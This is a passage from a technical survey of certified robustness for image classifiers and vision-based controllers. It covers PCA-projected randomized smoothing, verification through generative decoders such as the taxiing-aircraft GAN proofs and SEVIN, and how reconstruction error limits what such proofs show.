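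PCA helps even though the first layer of a network can already learn any linear projection. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that ordinary training does not optimize for robustness, so nothing steers it towards a projection that provides it. They also concede that the defence lowers the attacker's success rate but does not always make it negligible.

Results of this kind depend on which attacks the researchers thought of. Another projection defence kept only some of an image's frequency components, and other researchers later broke it with attacks designed for it. Pfrommer and colleagues give this failure as a direct reason for wanting a certificate.

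Zeng and colleagues obtained a valid radius for the original image by adding the noise inside the network. They split the network into an encoder and a classifier and smoothed only the classifier, which gives a radius in the latent space. If the encoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, dividing that radius by L gives a valid radius for the original image. L is hard to compute for a typical network, so they built the encoder from orthogonal layers, which preserve length and make L equal to 1.

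They aimed to make certification faster. With half of the residual blocks in a CIFAR-10 network made orthogonal and σ = 0.25, the time to certify an image fell from 11.2 to 7.9 seconds, while the average radius fell from 0.47 to 0.44 and accuracy from 81% to 78%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the time fell from about 100 to 48 seconds and the average radius from 0.65 to 0.53.

Certification was faster because the noisy copies skipped the first layers, not because of compression. The latent space in the main CIFAR-10 experiment had over 30,000 dimensions, about ten times as many as the input. A linear encoder that preserves every distance cannot reduce the number of dimensions, since doing so would shrink some directions to zero. But the proof only requires that the encoder never increase a distance, and PCA meets this condition even when it discards most directions.

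### Adding noise to the principal components

Projected randomized smoothing encodes an image x as E(x) = Uᵀx, where the columns of U are the first k principal components and pixel values are shifted to run from −½ to ½. To classify an image, the method computes these k coordinates, adds Gaussian noise to them, reconstructs a full image from each noisy copy and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. Pfrommer and colleagues fine-tune the classifier for 20 epochs to adapt it to the reconstructions.

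The certified region follows in two steps. Suppose the vote is certified within radius R around Uᵀx in the latent space. A change δ to the image moves the coordinates from Uᵀx to Uᵀx + Uᵀδ, so the prediction stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

We can write δ = Uβ + ν, where Uβ lies along the kept components and ν is perpendicular to them. The components are perpendicular to each other and have length one, so Uᵀδ = β. The condition is therefore ‖β‖ ≤ R, with no limit on ν.

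If the input has three numbers, this region is an infinitely long cylinder of radius R when k = 2 and the slab between two parallel planes when k = 1. For CIFAR-10 images and k = 450, it is a 450-dimensional ball extended infinitely along the other 2,622 directions, although only the part inside the cube of possible images matters.

Because the certificate uses Euclidean distance, it avoids the lossy conversion from pixels to boxes in the deterministic PCA theorem.

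The noise can also be added before compression. If one adds Gaussian noise to all 3,072 numbers and then projects, the k coordinates receive independent Gaussian noise with the same σ. Projected smoothing is therefore the same as ordinary smoothing of a classifier that has PCA built in. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, confirm the general rule that the ordinary certificate still holds when a fixed projection follows the noise. Pfrommer and colleagues add that such a classifier is also robust to any change that the projection removes.

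### Results on two sets of photographs

The experiments use CIFAR-10 with k = 450 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs taken from the street, with k = 150. Each image in both sets consists of 3,072 numbers. For the main comparison, Pfrommer and colleagues certified 500 test images, using a million noisy copies of each. The volumes below are medians over correctly classified images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
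|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER (ellipsoids) | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| Smoothing with ℓ1 balls | 83.8% | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ | 93.0% | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ |
| Smoothing with ℓ∞ balls | 85.4% | 10⁻⁶¹⁰² | 92.6% | 10⁻⁶¹⁷¹ |

ANCER, the strongest competing method, fits a separate noise distribution to each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that noise may vary between inputs if it stays constant within each certified region. Pfrommer and colleagues left out the component of ANCER that keeps its certificates consistent with one another, so the volumes they report for it are too large and not mathematically valid. The volumes from projected smoothing are still larger, by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN.

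On CIFAR-10, 450 principal components generally gave better certificates than 1,500 random directions, so the choice of components matters. The exact number of components, k, seems less critical, since accuracy was similar for any k of at least 300. As k falls, the certified volume grows, but below some point the reconstructions become too poor to classify.

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested whether attacks can exploit the discarded directions. They attacked an unprotected classifier by changing images only along low-variance components, outside those that account for 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10 or 95% in SVHN. These attacks succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size, and people could still easily recognize the altered images.

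However, the restricted attacks needed about four times the per-pixel limit of an ordinary attack to succeed as often. Low-variance directions are a weakness, but small changes along them are not the most effective attack.

### What the volume measures

On CIFAR-10, the volume for projected smoothing is 10¹²⁰² times that for ordinary smoothing, which is a factor of only about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. The median volume for ordinary smoothing equals that of a ball with radius 0.5, and the volume for projected smoothing equals that of a ball with radius 1.24. On SVHN the corresponding radii are 0.54 and 4.1.

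Along a kept component, the projected region extends only to distance R, and the measured values of R were very similar to those of ordinary smoothing. An attacker who can choose the direction will look for the nearest point outside the region, which is no further away than with ordinary smoothing.

The reported volumes also give little information about the certified radius R. Pfrommer and colleagues cannot compute the exact volume of the cylinder inside the cube, so they calculate a lower bound. They combine a ball of radius r in the kept directions with a slice of a smaller cube in the discarded ones. A larger r enlarges the ball but leaves less room for the slice, and the r that gives the largest bound is never above k/(2d), which is 0.073 for CIFAR-10 and 0.024 for SVHN. If R is larger than this best r, the calculation uses the best r. An image with a certified radius of 0.5 therefore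 gets the same volume as it would with a radius of 0.08.

The figures mostly reflect how many directions the classifier ignores. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would get the highest possible score, because its certified region would be the whole cube, with volume 1.

In a further experiment, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked both kinds of smoothed classifier while restricting the length of the change along the high-variance components. When they allowed no such change and raised the per-pixel limit from 8 to 32 grey levels, accuracy fell from 76% to 59% with ordinary smoothing but stayed at 79% with projected smoothing. When they allowed a high-variance change of length 1 and set the per-pixel limit to 8 grey levels, accuracy was 34% with ordinary smoothing and 35% with projected smoothing. Projection helps against attackers who rely on low-variance changes, but in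 this experiment it did almost nothing against small changes with a substantial high-variance part.

Regions that extend farther in some directions than in others need some measure besides the radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes one for noise that varies by direction, and keeps the radius of the largest ball inside the region as a separate measure. For projected smoothing, that radius is R.

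### Images the classifier cannot tell apart

Suppose two images have the same k coordinates and differ only in the discarded components, but a person would label them differently. Their difference δ satisfies Uᵀδ = 0, so each image lies in the other's certified region, however small R is. The certificate therefore proves that the classifier gives both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

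The two-variable example, in which PCA drops the direction that determines the class, is such a case. An example for photographs would be a numeral filled with a fine checkerboard of light and dark pixels on a grey background. A person would see the numeral, but the leading components of photographs mostly describe smooth variation, so the checkerboard would largely disappear in the reconstruction and leave plain grey.

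*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the general idea of invariance-based adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that a person would label differently but the classifier labels the same. The paper found that even ordinary ImageNet networks ignore much of what people use to tell classes apart. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training classifiers to be robust to norm-bounded changes makes them more vulnerable to such examples.

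Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem on a certified classifier in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For 87% of MNIST test images, the classifier provably gives the correct class under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers altered digits within this limit until people read them as other digits. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on only 12% of those altered by hand.

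This objection applies much less to ordinary smoothing of photographs, because the balls it certifies are small. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the main object in two ImageNet photographs with a pineapple and a strawberry, the changes had Euclidean lengths of 19 and 22, compared with a typical certified radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the images differ in size, but the gap is wide. Projected smoothing, by contrast, sets no limit on changes in the discarded directions.

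It is unclear how often this matters in practice. On unaltered test images, projection lowered accuracy by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about one on SVHN, so it seems that few natural images depend on the discarded components. The loss is still somewhat more than the "nothing" that Pfrommer and colleagues say these features contribute to accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun found that low-variance components were more useful than high-variance ones for classifying TinyImageNet, which suggests that the loss could be larger for more varied photographs. In any case, accuracy on natural images is poor evidence about an attacker who deliberately hides something in the components the classifier ignores.

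One could shorten the cylinder and claim robustness only to discarded changes too small to alter what a person sees. But the right length depends on the image and the direction. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

### Later work on smoothing and dimension

Projected smoothing has not yet been shown to produce the expected gains on large images. Pfrommer and colleagues expected the volume of the certified region to increase even more on ImageNet, but calculating the lower bound took more memory than their computer had. Checking whether a particular change lies in the certified region is still easy, since it only requires computing ‖Uᵀδ‖.

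Xia and colleagues reduce the dimension without discarding any pixels. They split each image into two interleaved half-size images, smooth a classifier on each and add the vote shares. If both classifiers give the leading class a share q, the certified radius is √2 · σΦ⁻¹(q), which is 41% larger than the usual σΦ⁻¹(q). The gain depends on each classifier being about as confident with half the pixels as a single classifier would be with all of them.

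Other recent papers focus on reducing computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling in the input space with calculations in a low-dimensional space of class probabilities. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation per image and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares. Both methods use compression to calculate the certificate, and neither requires the classifier to ignore any part of the image.

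Khilji and colleagues note that replacing PCA with a learned, non-linear encoder would require a proven limit on how far the encoder can stretch distances. Without one, the radius applies only to the latent space. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smooths bird classifiers in an image generator's latent space and states its radii in that space, so they do not limit the number or size of the pixel changes an attacker may make.

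Khilji and colleagues show that discarding noisy copies that decode to unrealistic images, and counting only the remaining votes, can invalidate the certificate, because the proportion of copies accepted may change when the input moves. In their one-dimensional example, applying the usual formula to the remaining votes gives a radius of 0.19, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. The formula remains valid if the accepted copies form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. For other filters, including the rejected copies in the total when calculating each class's share gives a valid but often smaller radius.

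## Verifying a classifier on the images a decoder can produce

Decoder-only analysis leaves the classifier F unchanged, unlike built-in PCA and randomized smoothing. The analyst places a decoder D in front of F and verifies the combined network F(D(z)) for every z in a set Z of latent points. A verifier that can't handle thousands of pixel inputs may handle two or eight latent inputs, although the decoder's layers make the network larger.

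### What the proof covers

Suppose a verifier proves that F(D(z)) is "3" for every z in Z. Then F returns "3" for every image in D(Z), the set of images that the decoder D produces from points in Z. This follows by substitution, whatever the quality of the decoder. The proof gives no information about images outside D(Z), even those close to it.

In the four-pixel example of PCA-guided search, the classifier gave every image in the search space the same answer, although changing two pixels by 0.03 each reversed that answer. A proof restricted to the search space would have been valid but missed this error.

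To conclude anything about real images, one also has to know two things that the verifier does not check: that the images lie in D(Z), or close enough to it, and that the label in the property is correct for everything in D(Z).

### Turning a head and adding a moustache

The simplest choice for Z is a line segment. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decode the points on the segment between the two encodings. The decoded images look like the same head at intermediate angles. Mirman et al. then verify a classifier that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". None of the attributes concerns the pose, so the classifier's outputs should stay the same along the segment.

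A segment is easy to follow through a ReLU network because each layer turns it into a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever the input of some ReLU crosses zero. Following the chain through all layers gives an exact result. Many standard verifiers instead enclose the possible activations in a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. Such a set includes the pixel-by-pixel average of a head facing left and a head facing right, which isn't a picture of any head. Mirman and colleagues tried two verifiers of this kind on a similar task with MNIST digits, and neither could prove anything.

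The exact chain can become too large for the computer's memory, so ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, replaces runs of short segments with boxes. In their example, a chain has four segments, which account for 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the latent points. A ReLU layer splits two of them, making six. ApproxLine puts the first five in one box with a weight of 60% and leaves the last unchanged. If the whole box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, at least 60% of the latent points are classified correctly. The method can thus bound the share of latent points classified correctly, even when some are misclassified. These bounds hold with certainty, unlike the guarantees of randomized smoothing.

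The experiments used 64 × 64 pixel photographs of celebrities and autoencoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions. The decoder had about 74,000 neurons and the classifier about 25,000, whereas the exact trees of Nolte and colleagues were limited to a few dozen. For 100 pairs of photographs, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds.

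For one turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that the classifier's answers for at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the entire segment. For one face with a gradually added moustache, they proved this for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" changed, but it stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

These results are about single photographs, and a failure does not show whether the classifier or the decoder is wrong. The direction in latent space that adds a moustache may also add some beard, in which case the change in the classifier's output is correct. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this. One can use a trusted decoder to check a classifier, or a trusted classifier to check a decoder. If neither is trusted, one can only check whether the two agree.

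### Giving each change its own direction

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) object in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that images decoded between two latent points may also differ in unintended ways. Images decoded between two orientations of a face may change its gender. Between an image and a copy rotated by 30°, the decoder may produce an image rotated by 90°. Their framework, GCERT, retrains the decoder so that a change such as adding rain, changing the artistic style or closing the eyes corresponds to movement along one latent direction.

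They require each direction to be independent, meaning that moving along it changes nothing else, and continuous, meaning that the image's content changes gradually. To find independent directions, they compute the Jacobian J at a latent point, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. They separate JᵀJ into noise and a part with few effective dimensions, then take the main perpendicular directions of that part. This resembles PCA, except that it ranks directions by how strongly they affect the decoded image. For continuity, they require the distance in meaning between two decoded images to be within a constant factor of the distance between their latent points.

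A change of limited strength is then a line segment, on which the verifier can be both sound and complete. For a network with L layers of N neurons, Yuan and colleagues give the worst-case complexity as around (N²)ᴸ, compared with (2ᴺ)ᴸ for a region with more dimensions. They also report that their sets of rotated and otherwise geometrically altered images are about 60% tighter than those of the best earlier method.

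But "complete" applies only to the segment. The segment may miss some images of closing eyes or include other images, depending on how well the training worked, which is hard to check. Perpendicular latent directions can still mix two properties that usually occur together in the training photographs. The Jacobian describes only small steps, so a direction's meaning may change further along. The distance in meaning is, in the paper's words, "an implicit metric", with no formula that a verifier could use. Yuan and colleagues warn that GCERT cannot certify changes missing from the decoder's training data, such as opening eyes when all the training photographs show closed ones.

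Some semantic changes need no decoder. Yuan and colleagues point out that brightening an image adds the same number to every pixel, and changing its contrast multiplies every pixel by the same number. The versions of a photograph produced by either change therefore form a line segment in pixel space. A verifier can check this segment directly, and the result holds for the real photograph instead of a reconstruction. Decoders are more useful for changes that nobody can write as a formula.

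### Every digit a generator can draw

A segment covers variations of one or two images. To cover a whole class, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, trained a separate GAN generator for each digit and defined two properties. A classifier is globally correct, up to an error δ, if for each digit c a random latent point decodes to an image classified as c with probability at least 1 − δ. It is globally robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all latent points within ε of the random point also decode to images classified as c.

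They estimated correctness for eight classifiers, using generators trained on ordinary MNIST digits and others trained on a larger set that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table shows five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | MNIST test set | Ordinary generator | Generator with altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
| Large, ordinary training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
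| Small, trained on altered digits | 99.90% | 97.84% | 95.2% |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |
| Trained to resist attacks (Mądry and colleagues) | 99.6% | 98.87% | 93.17% |

The classifiers perform almost identically on the test set but differ by up to five percentage points on generated images with the altered digits. Much of this difference seems to come from the rotations and shifts, since training on altered digits helps. Rotating and shifting the test images might have revealed the difference without a generator.

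These percentages are estimates from random samples, not proofs. Fijalkow and Gupta calculate that 10,000 samples give a precision of about one percentage point. Global robustness would need a formal check around each sampled point, and one check took them between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take a week for a single classifier. They considered this out of reach for comparing classifiers and searched for violations instead, which took less than a minute. (The same decoders can generate tests more systematically, which is a subject of its own.)

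They also asked five people to judge 100 generated digits. People correctly identified 96 of them, and the other four were unrecognizable or looked like a different digit. If this rate is typical, about 4% of the labels in the property are wrong or meaningless, which is as large as some of the error rates in the table. Several classifiers agree with the ordinary generator more than 99% of the time, so their scores partly depend on guessing which generator produced an illegible image.

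The choice of generator seems to matter little when the training data are similar. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two sets of generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images per digit in each half, and got much the same results from both.

### A generator in place of a camera

The most complete proofs of this kind are for vehicle-steering networks, not classifiers. The construction is the same, but the property limits a steering angle instead of requiring a class. Steering also has an advantage for verification because the correct answer depends on the vehicle's position, which can be an input to the decoder.

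In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that keeps a small aircraft on the runway as it taxis at 5 metres per second. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the aircraft is 2 metres off centre and points straight ahead, it should steer back by about 1.5°.

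No one can list all possible images of a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers and outputs a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. The latent numbers are meant to capture everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The original camera images are in colour and have 200 × 360 pixels (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*), so most of the dimensionality reduction happens before the generator is involved.

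The combined network has four inputs instead of 128. The proof then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could occupy at the next step.
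4. Repeat this from cell to cell to find where the aircraft could end up.

Every step is conservative, so if no path from a cell leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe when it starts there. If some path does, the result is inconclusive, because the approximations may have created that path.

Katz and colleagues proved that, for images from the generator, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells are those near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no room to turn. They also proved, for the same images, that an aircraft starting within 10° of the correct heading reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

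Verifiers work best with plain ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it, a process called distillation. A simple generator trained directly against the GAN's second network left out most views containing a centre-line dash. A proof based on that generator would have covered far fewer situations, and no one could have detected this from the proof alone.

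They also restricted both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. Each had run from −1 to 1 in training, but after the first verification results they noticed that values near the limits often produced flawed images. The restriction is reasonable because a controller needn't handle images that no camera would take, but it also means that they adjusted the set of images after seeing where the proof was difficult.

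### Measuring what the generator leaves out

Katz and colleagues therefore measured how well the generator covers the training images. For each training image, they computed the distance to the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing a single pixel from white to black, although the difference usually spreads over the whole image. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one.

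Finding the closest image is an optimization problem over the generator's few inputs, so the tool that verifies the controller can also solve it. The generator distilled from the convolutional one had clearly smaller distances than the generator that left out the dashes. Its worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Narrowing the latent range barely affected recall.

This is a sensible way to compare generators, but it does not extend the proof to the training images. As in the four-pixel example, a controller may react strongly to a small difference that the generator never produces. The measure also depends on the available images, which came from 200 metres of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

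### Less cautious approximations

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) tightens the approximations in this method. The original method pairs the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle in that cell, even if no single state has both. It then rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, and both approximation errors accumulate.

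To reduce them, Cai and colleagues use composition, which combines the equations of motion with the network so that the analysis keeps track of which steering angle belongs to which state. They also use unrolling, which joins two or three consecutive control steps into one larger network and rounds only at the end. The region where the taxiing aircraft eventually settles shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with composition and 240 with two unrolled steps.

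Their other test case was a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The generated images have up to 24 times as many values as the runway images, and the networks include convolutional and transformer layers. Simulations of the convolutional version showed 3,463 of the 10,000 cells to be unsafe. With a single step, the method could not prove any of the others safe, even those where the car was almost 60 metres away and barely moving. It failed because it rounds the car's movement up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but a cell is 60 centimetres long, so the analysis allows the car to advance a whole cell at every step until it crashes.

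Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. When Cai and colleagues let the controller act only five times a second instead of twenty, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the car braked slightly worse. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues consider this backwards, since faster control normally improves safety. Their method for the taxiing aircraft assumes continuous steering and replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin that covers the formula's error.

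These improvements concern the analysis of the combined network and do not close the gap between generated and real images. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. The four latent numbers in their braking system range only from −0.01 to 0.01, and they say that wider ranges, among other things, will need further improvements.

### Regions that share a label

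Katz and colleagues could give the generator the aircraft's position, but an ordinary autoencoder has no such input. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) instead mark out regions of the latent space and label each one. Their method, SEVIN, could be adapted to classifiers quite directly by replacing ranges of steering values with classes.

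They collected images and steering values from a driving simulator and trained a variational autoencoder that compresses each image of 5,120 pixels (80 × 64) to eight latent numbers. For each range of steering values, they took the latent points of images in that range, keeping those within two standard deviations of the group's average. The region to verify is the convex hull of these points (the smallest convex set that contains them all), optionally enlarged by a small margin. A standard verifier then checks whether the steering network's output stays within the range for every image decoded from the region.

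SEVIN proved all five properties for both steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. Two properties require steering to the correct side, and three require a value within narrower limits. Each proof took between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds.

To test robustness, Parameshwaran and Wang retrained the autoencoder on data that included images with altered brightness or motion blur and repeated the checks. Of 50 checks, 45 succeeded, all but one in less than a second. The failures were these:

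| Network | Change | Property not proved |
|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 80–120% | Steering between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| NvidiaNet | Brightness 60–140% | Steering between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| NvidiaNet | Blur over 3–4 pixels | Steering between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 50–150% | Steering between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness 50–150% | Steering never negative |

Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that ResNet18 is more robust. This is plausible, but they count a property as failed whenever the verifier cannot prove it, and they show no images that cause a violation. Some of the failures may be due to the verifier's approximations.

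For comparison, they checked the two properties about the correct side directly on the pixels, with altered brightness. This took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, about seven to eleven times as long as the corresponding checks with SEVIN. The times aren't directly comparable, because limits on each pixel describe a different set of images from a region in latent space. Still, they show that a network with eight inputs can be faster to check than one with 5,120, even with the decoder's extra layers. But the direct method also succeeded within seconds, so compression was not necessary for these properties.

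### Does the region deserve its label?

SEVIN depends on the claim that every point in a region decodes to an image whose correct steering value is within the region's range. Parameshwaran and Wang argue for this on the grounds that any point in the hull is a weighted average of points with suitable labels and that the decoder is continuous, but these premises do not imply it. Suppose the decoder is continuous, the latent space has one dimension, and the correct steering value at point t is t². The points −1 and 1 both have the value 1, but their hull contains 0, where the correct value is 0.

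Such a region would make the proof misleading, because a network that steers correctly everywhere would fail the check, and one that passed would provably steer wrongly on some of the images.

The paper is also unclear about where the labels come from. It describes the steering values as recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but its formal definition groups images by the output of the network under test. Taken literally, this definition would mean the check tests only whether the network is consistent with its own answers, so a network that always turned the wrong way could still pass.

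The main theorem states that the minimum of F over the decoded images of a region C equals the minimum of F(D(z)) over z in C. This is true even without the claim about labels or the assumption that both networks use ReLUs. The decoder in fact ends in a sigmoid, a smooth function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The paper then replaces the decoded images with the real images in the dataset, but the theorem does not justify this step.

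Parameshwaran and Wang make an assumption that could help close the gap: the steering value for an image x differs from the value for its reconstruction by at most some ε. They aim for an ε of about 1% of the output. If the assumption held for every real image encoded in C, a proof that F(D(z)) ≥ a on C would imply F(x) ≥ a − ε for all those images. Proving that the network never steers left would then require showing that the decoded images give at least ε instead of 0. The reported properties do not include this margin.

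The assumption is also hard to establish for all images, because it requires a bound on the effect of reconstruction errors for every image, not just a small average effect. An adversarial example would typically violate it. The encoder and decoder tend to remove the faint pattern that changes the network's answer, so the network's outputs for the image and its reconstruction may differ greatly. The proof also doesn't cover unusual images whose latent points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, unless the added margin includes them.

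### Allowing for images near the range

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, explicitly assume in their proof that for every state and environment, the real image lies within ε of some image the generator can produce for the same state. The verifier must therefore consider each generated image together with everything within ε of it. If the assumption holds, this larger set contains all real images, so safety for the set implies safety for the real system.

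Proving this for all starting states at once would be too slow. Ma and colleagues instead draw N starting states at random and verify each of them against all latent values of the generator. If the verifier succeeds for a share s of them, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

s − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with confidence 1 − δ. They use N = 2,000. If all 2,000 proofs succeeded, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 97% of starting states are safe. The guarantee is probabilistic about where the vehicle starts but covers the worst case for what the camera sees, hence "semi-probabilistic". It also applies only for a fixed number of steps.

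Ma and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale physical model car. They retrained the steering network with a penalty that makes safety easier to prove, which raised the guaranteed probability well above that of the competing training methods. Because retraining changes the network, this approach suits a developer better than an auditor, as does built-in PCA.

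The verification result depends heavily on the assumption about ε, but the paper gives no value for ε. No finite set of images can confirm the assumption, because it concerns every possible environment. The distances that Katz and colleagues compute could still rule out values that are too small, since ε must be at least the largest distance found for any real image. A larger ε makes the assumption more likely to hold but makes the proof harder.

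Allowing for these nearby images also gives up part of the benefit of compression, because the verifier again has to account for changes to every pixel as well as to the latent numbers. This is feasible for the 128-pixel greyscale images in these experiments, and Ma and colleagues name the low resolution as a limitation. For photographs with thousands of pixels, allowing for nearby images would bring back much of the difficulty that the decoder was supposed to remove.

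## How much the reconstruction loses

A proof about decoded images applies to a real image x only if the classifier assigns the same label to x and its reconstruction D(E(x)). A low reconstruction error on a test set does not guarantee this.

### Average error, worst-case error and change in output

If x̂ stands for D(E(x)), the loss can mean any of these:

- the average error, which is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖ over a test set
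- the worst-case error, which is the largest ‖x − x̂‖ over all inputs in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has collected
- the change in output, which is the difference between the classifier's scores for x and for x̂.

The average reconstruction error can be low even when the error on some inputs is high. If 9,999 test images have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 5, the average is 0.0105. The size of an error also doesn't determine how much the classifier's output changes, because the classifier is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

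The four-pixel classifier described earlier checks whether pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2. If PCA keeps only the component (½, ½, ½, ½) and the average image is (0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50), the decoder reconstructs the image (0.50, 0.46, 0.50, 0.50) as (0.48, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49). No pixel changes by more than 0.04 and the Euclidean error is 0.047, but pixel 2 is now brighter than pixel 1, so the class changes. The image (0.46, 0.50, 0.90, 0.10) has the same reconstruction and an error twelve times as large, yet it keeps its class because almost all of its error is in pixels 3 and 4, which the classifier ignores.

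The recall measure of Katz and colleagues is about distances between images, whereas SEVIN assumes a limit on the change in output.

### From the reconstruction back to the image

A Lipschitz constant connects the two. Let s(x) be the score of class A minus the score of class B. This difference has Lipschitz constant L if |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. It follows that

s(x) ≥ s(x̂) − L‖x − x̂‖.

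If the classifier scores A above B on the reconstruction by a margin s(x̂) greater than L‖x − x̂‖, then it also scores A above B on the real image. With more than two classes, this condition must hold against every other class to guarantee that the classifier picks A.

For L = 10 and a reconstruction error of 0.05, the margin must exceed 0.5. A margin of 0.6 guarantees that A still leads by at least 0.1 on the real image. With a margin of 0.4, A could be behind by 0.1, so its lead is not guaranteed. In the four-pixel example, L is √2, so the error of 0.047 requires a margin above 0.066. The actual margin is 0.02, so the condition rightly fails.

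This inequality is useful for whole regions of images, since one can simply run the classifier on a single known image. Suppose a verifier has proved a margin of at least m for every image decoded from a latent region Z, and no real image encoded in Z has a reconstruction error above e. If m is greater than Le, the verified result also holds for all those real images. This requires a worst-case error and a proven bound on L, and both are hard to get.

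The simplest bound on L is the product of the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a distance. If six layers can each at most triple a distance, the bound is 3⁶ = 729, and an error of 0.05 then requires a margin above 36. The true constant may be far smaller, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. For example, one layer might triple the first of two numbers and divide the second by three, and the next layer might do the reverse. Together they change nothing, so L is 1, but the bound is 9.

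An error of 0.05 is also optimistic for images, because it is less than half a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit. An error of ten grey levels per pixel is a distance of 1.1, which would require a margin of 11 even with L = 10.

A loose bound can make a proof fail even when the statement is true. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tried to prove that an MNIST classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A common method based on linear approximations succeeded for 0.4% of the test images, and their tighter method succeeded for 87.8% with the same network. Both methods bound the outputs over a region instead of using a Lipschitz constant, but loose Lipschitz bounds make proofs fail in the same way.

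One could also bound the change in output directly. *QEBVerif* (2022) does this for a network and a copy that uses less precise numbers. It translates both into constraints and has a solver check whether their outputs can differ by more than a given amount for any input in a region. In principle, the same approach could compare F(x) with F(D(E(x))). But the solver would have to handle the full input, the encoder, the decoder and two copies of the classifier, a larger problem than the one compression was supposed to simplify.

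### Proving a worst-case error

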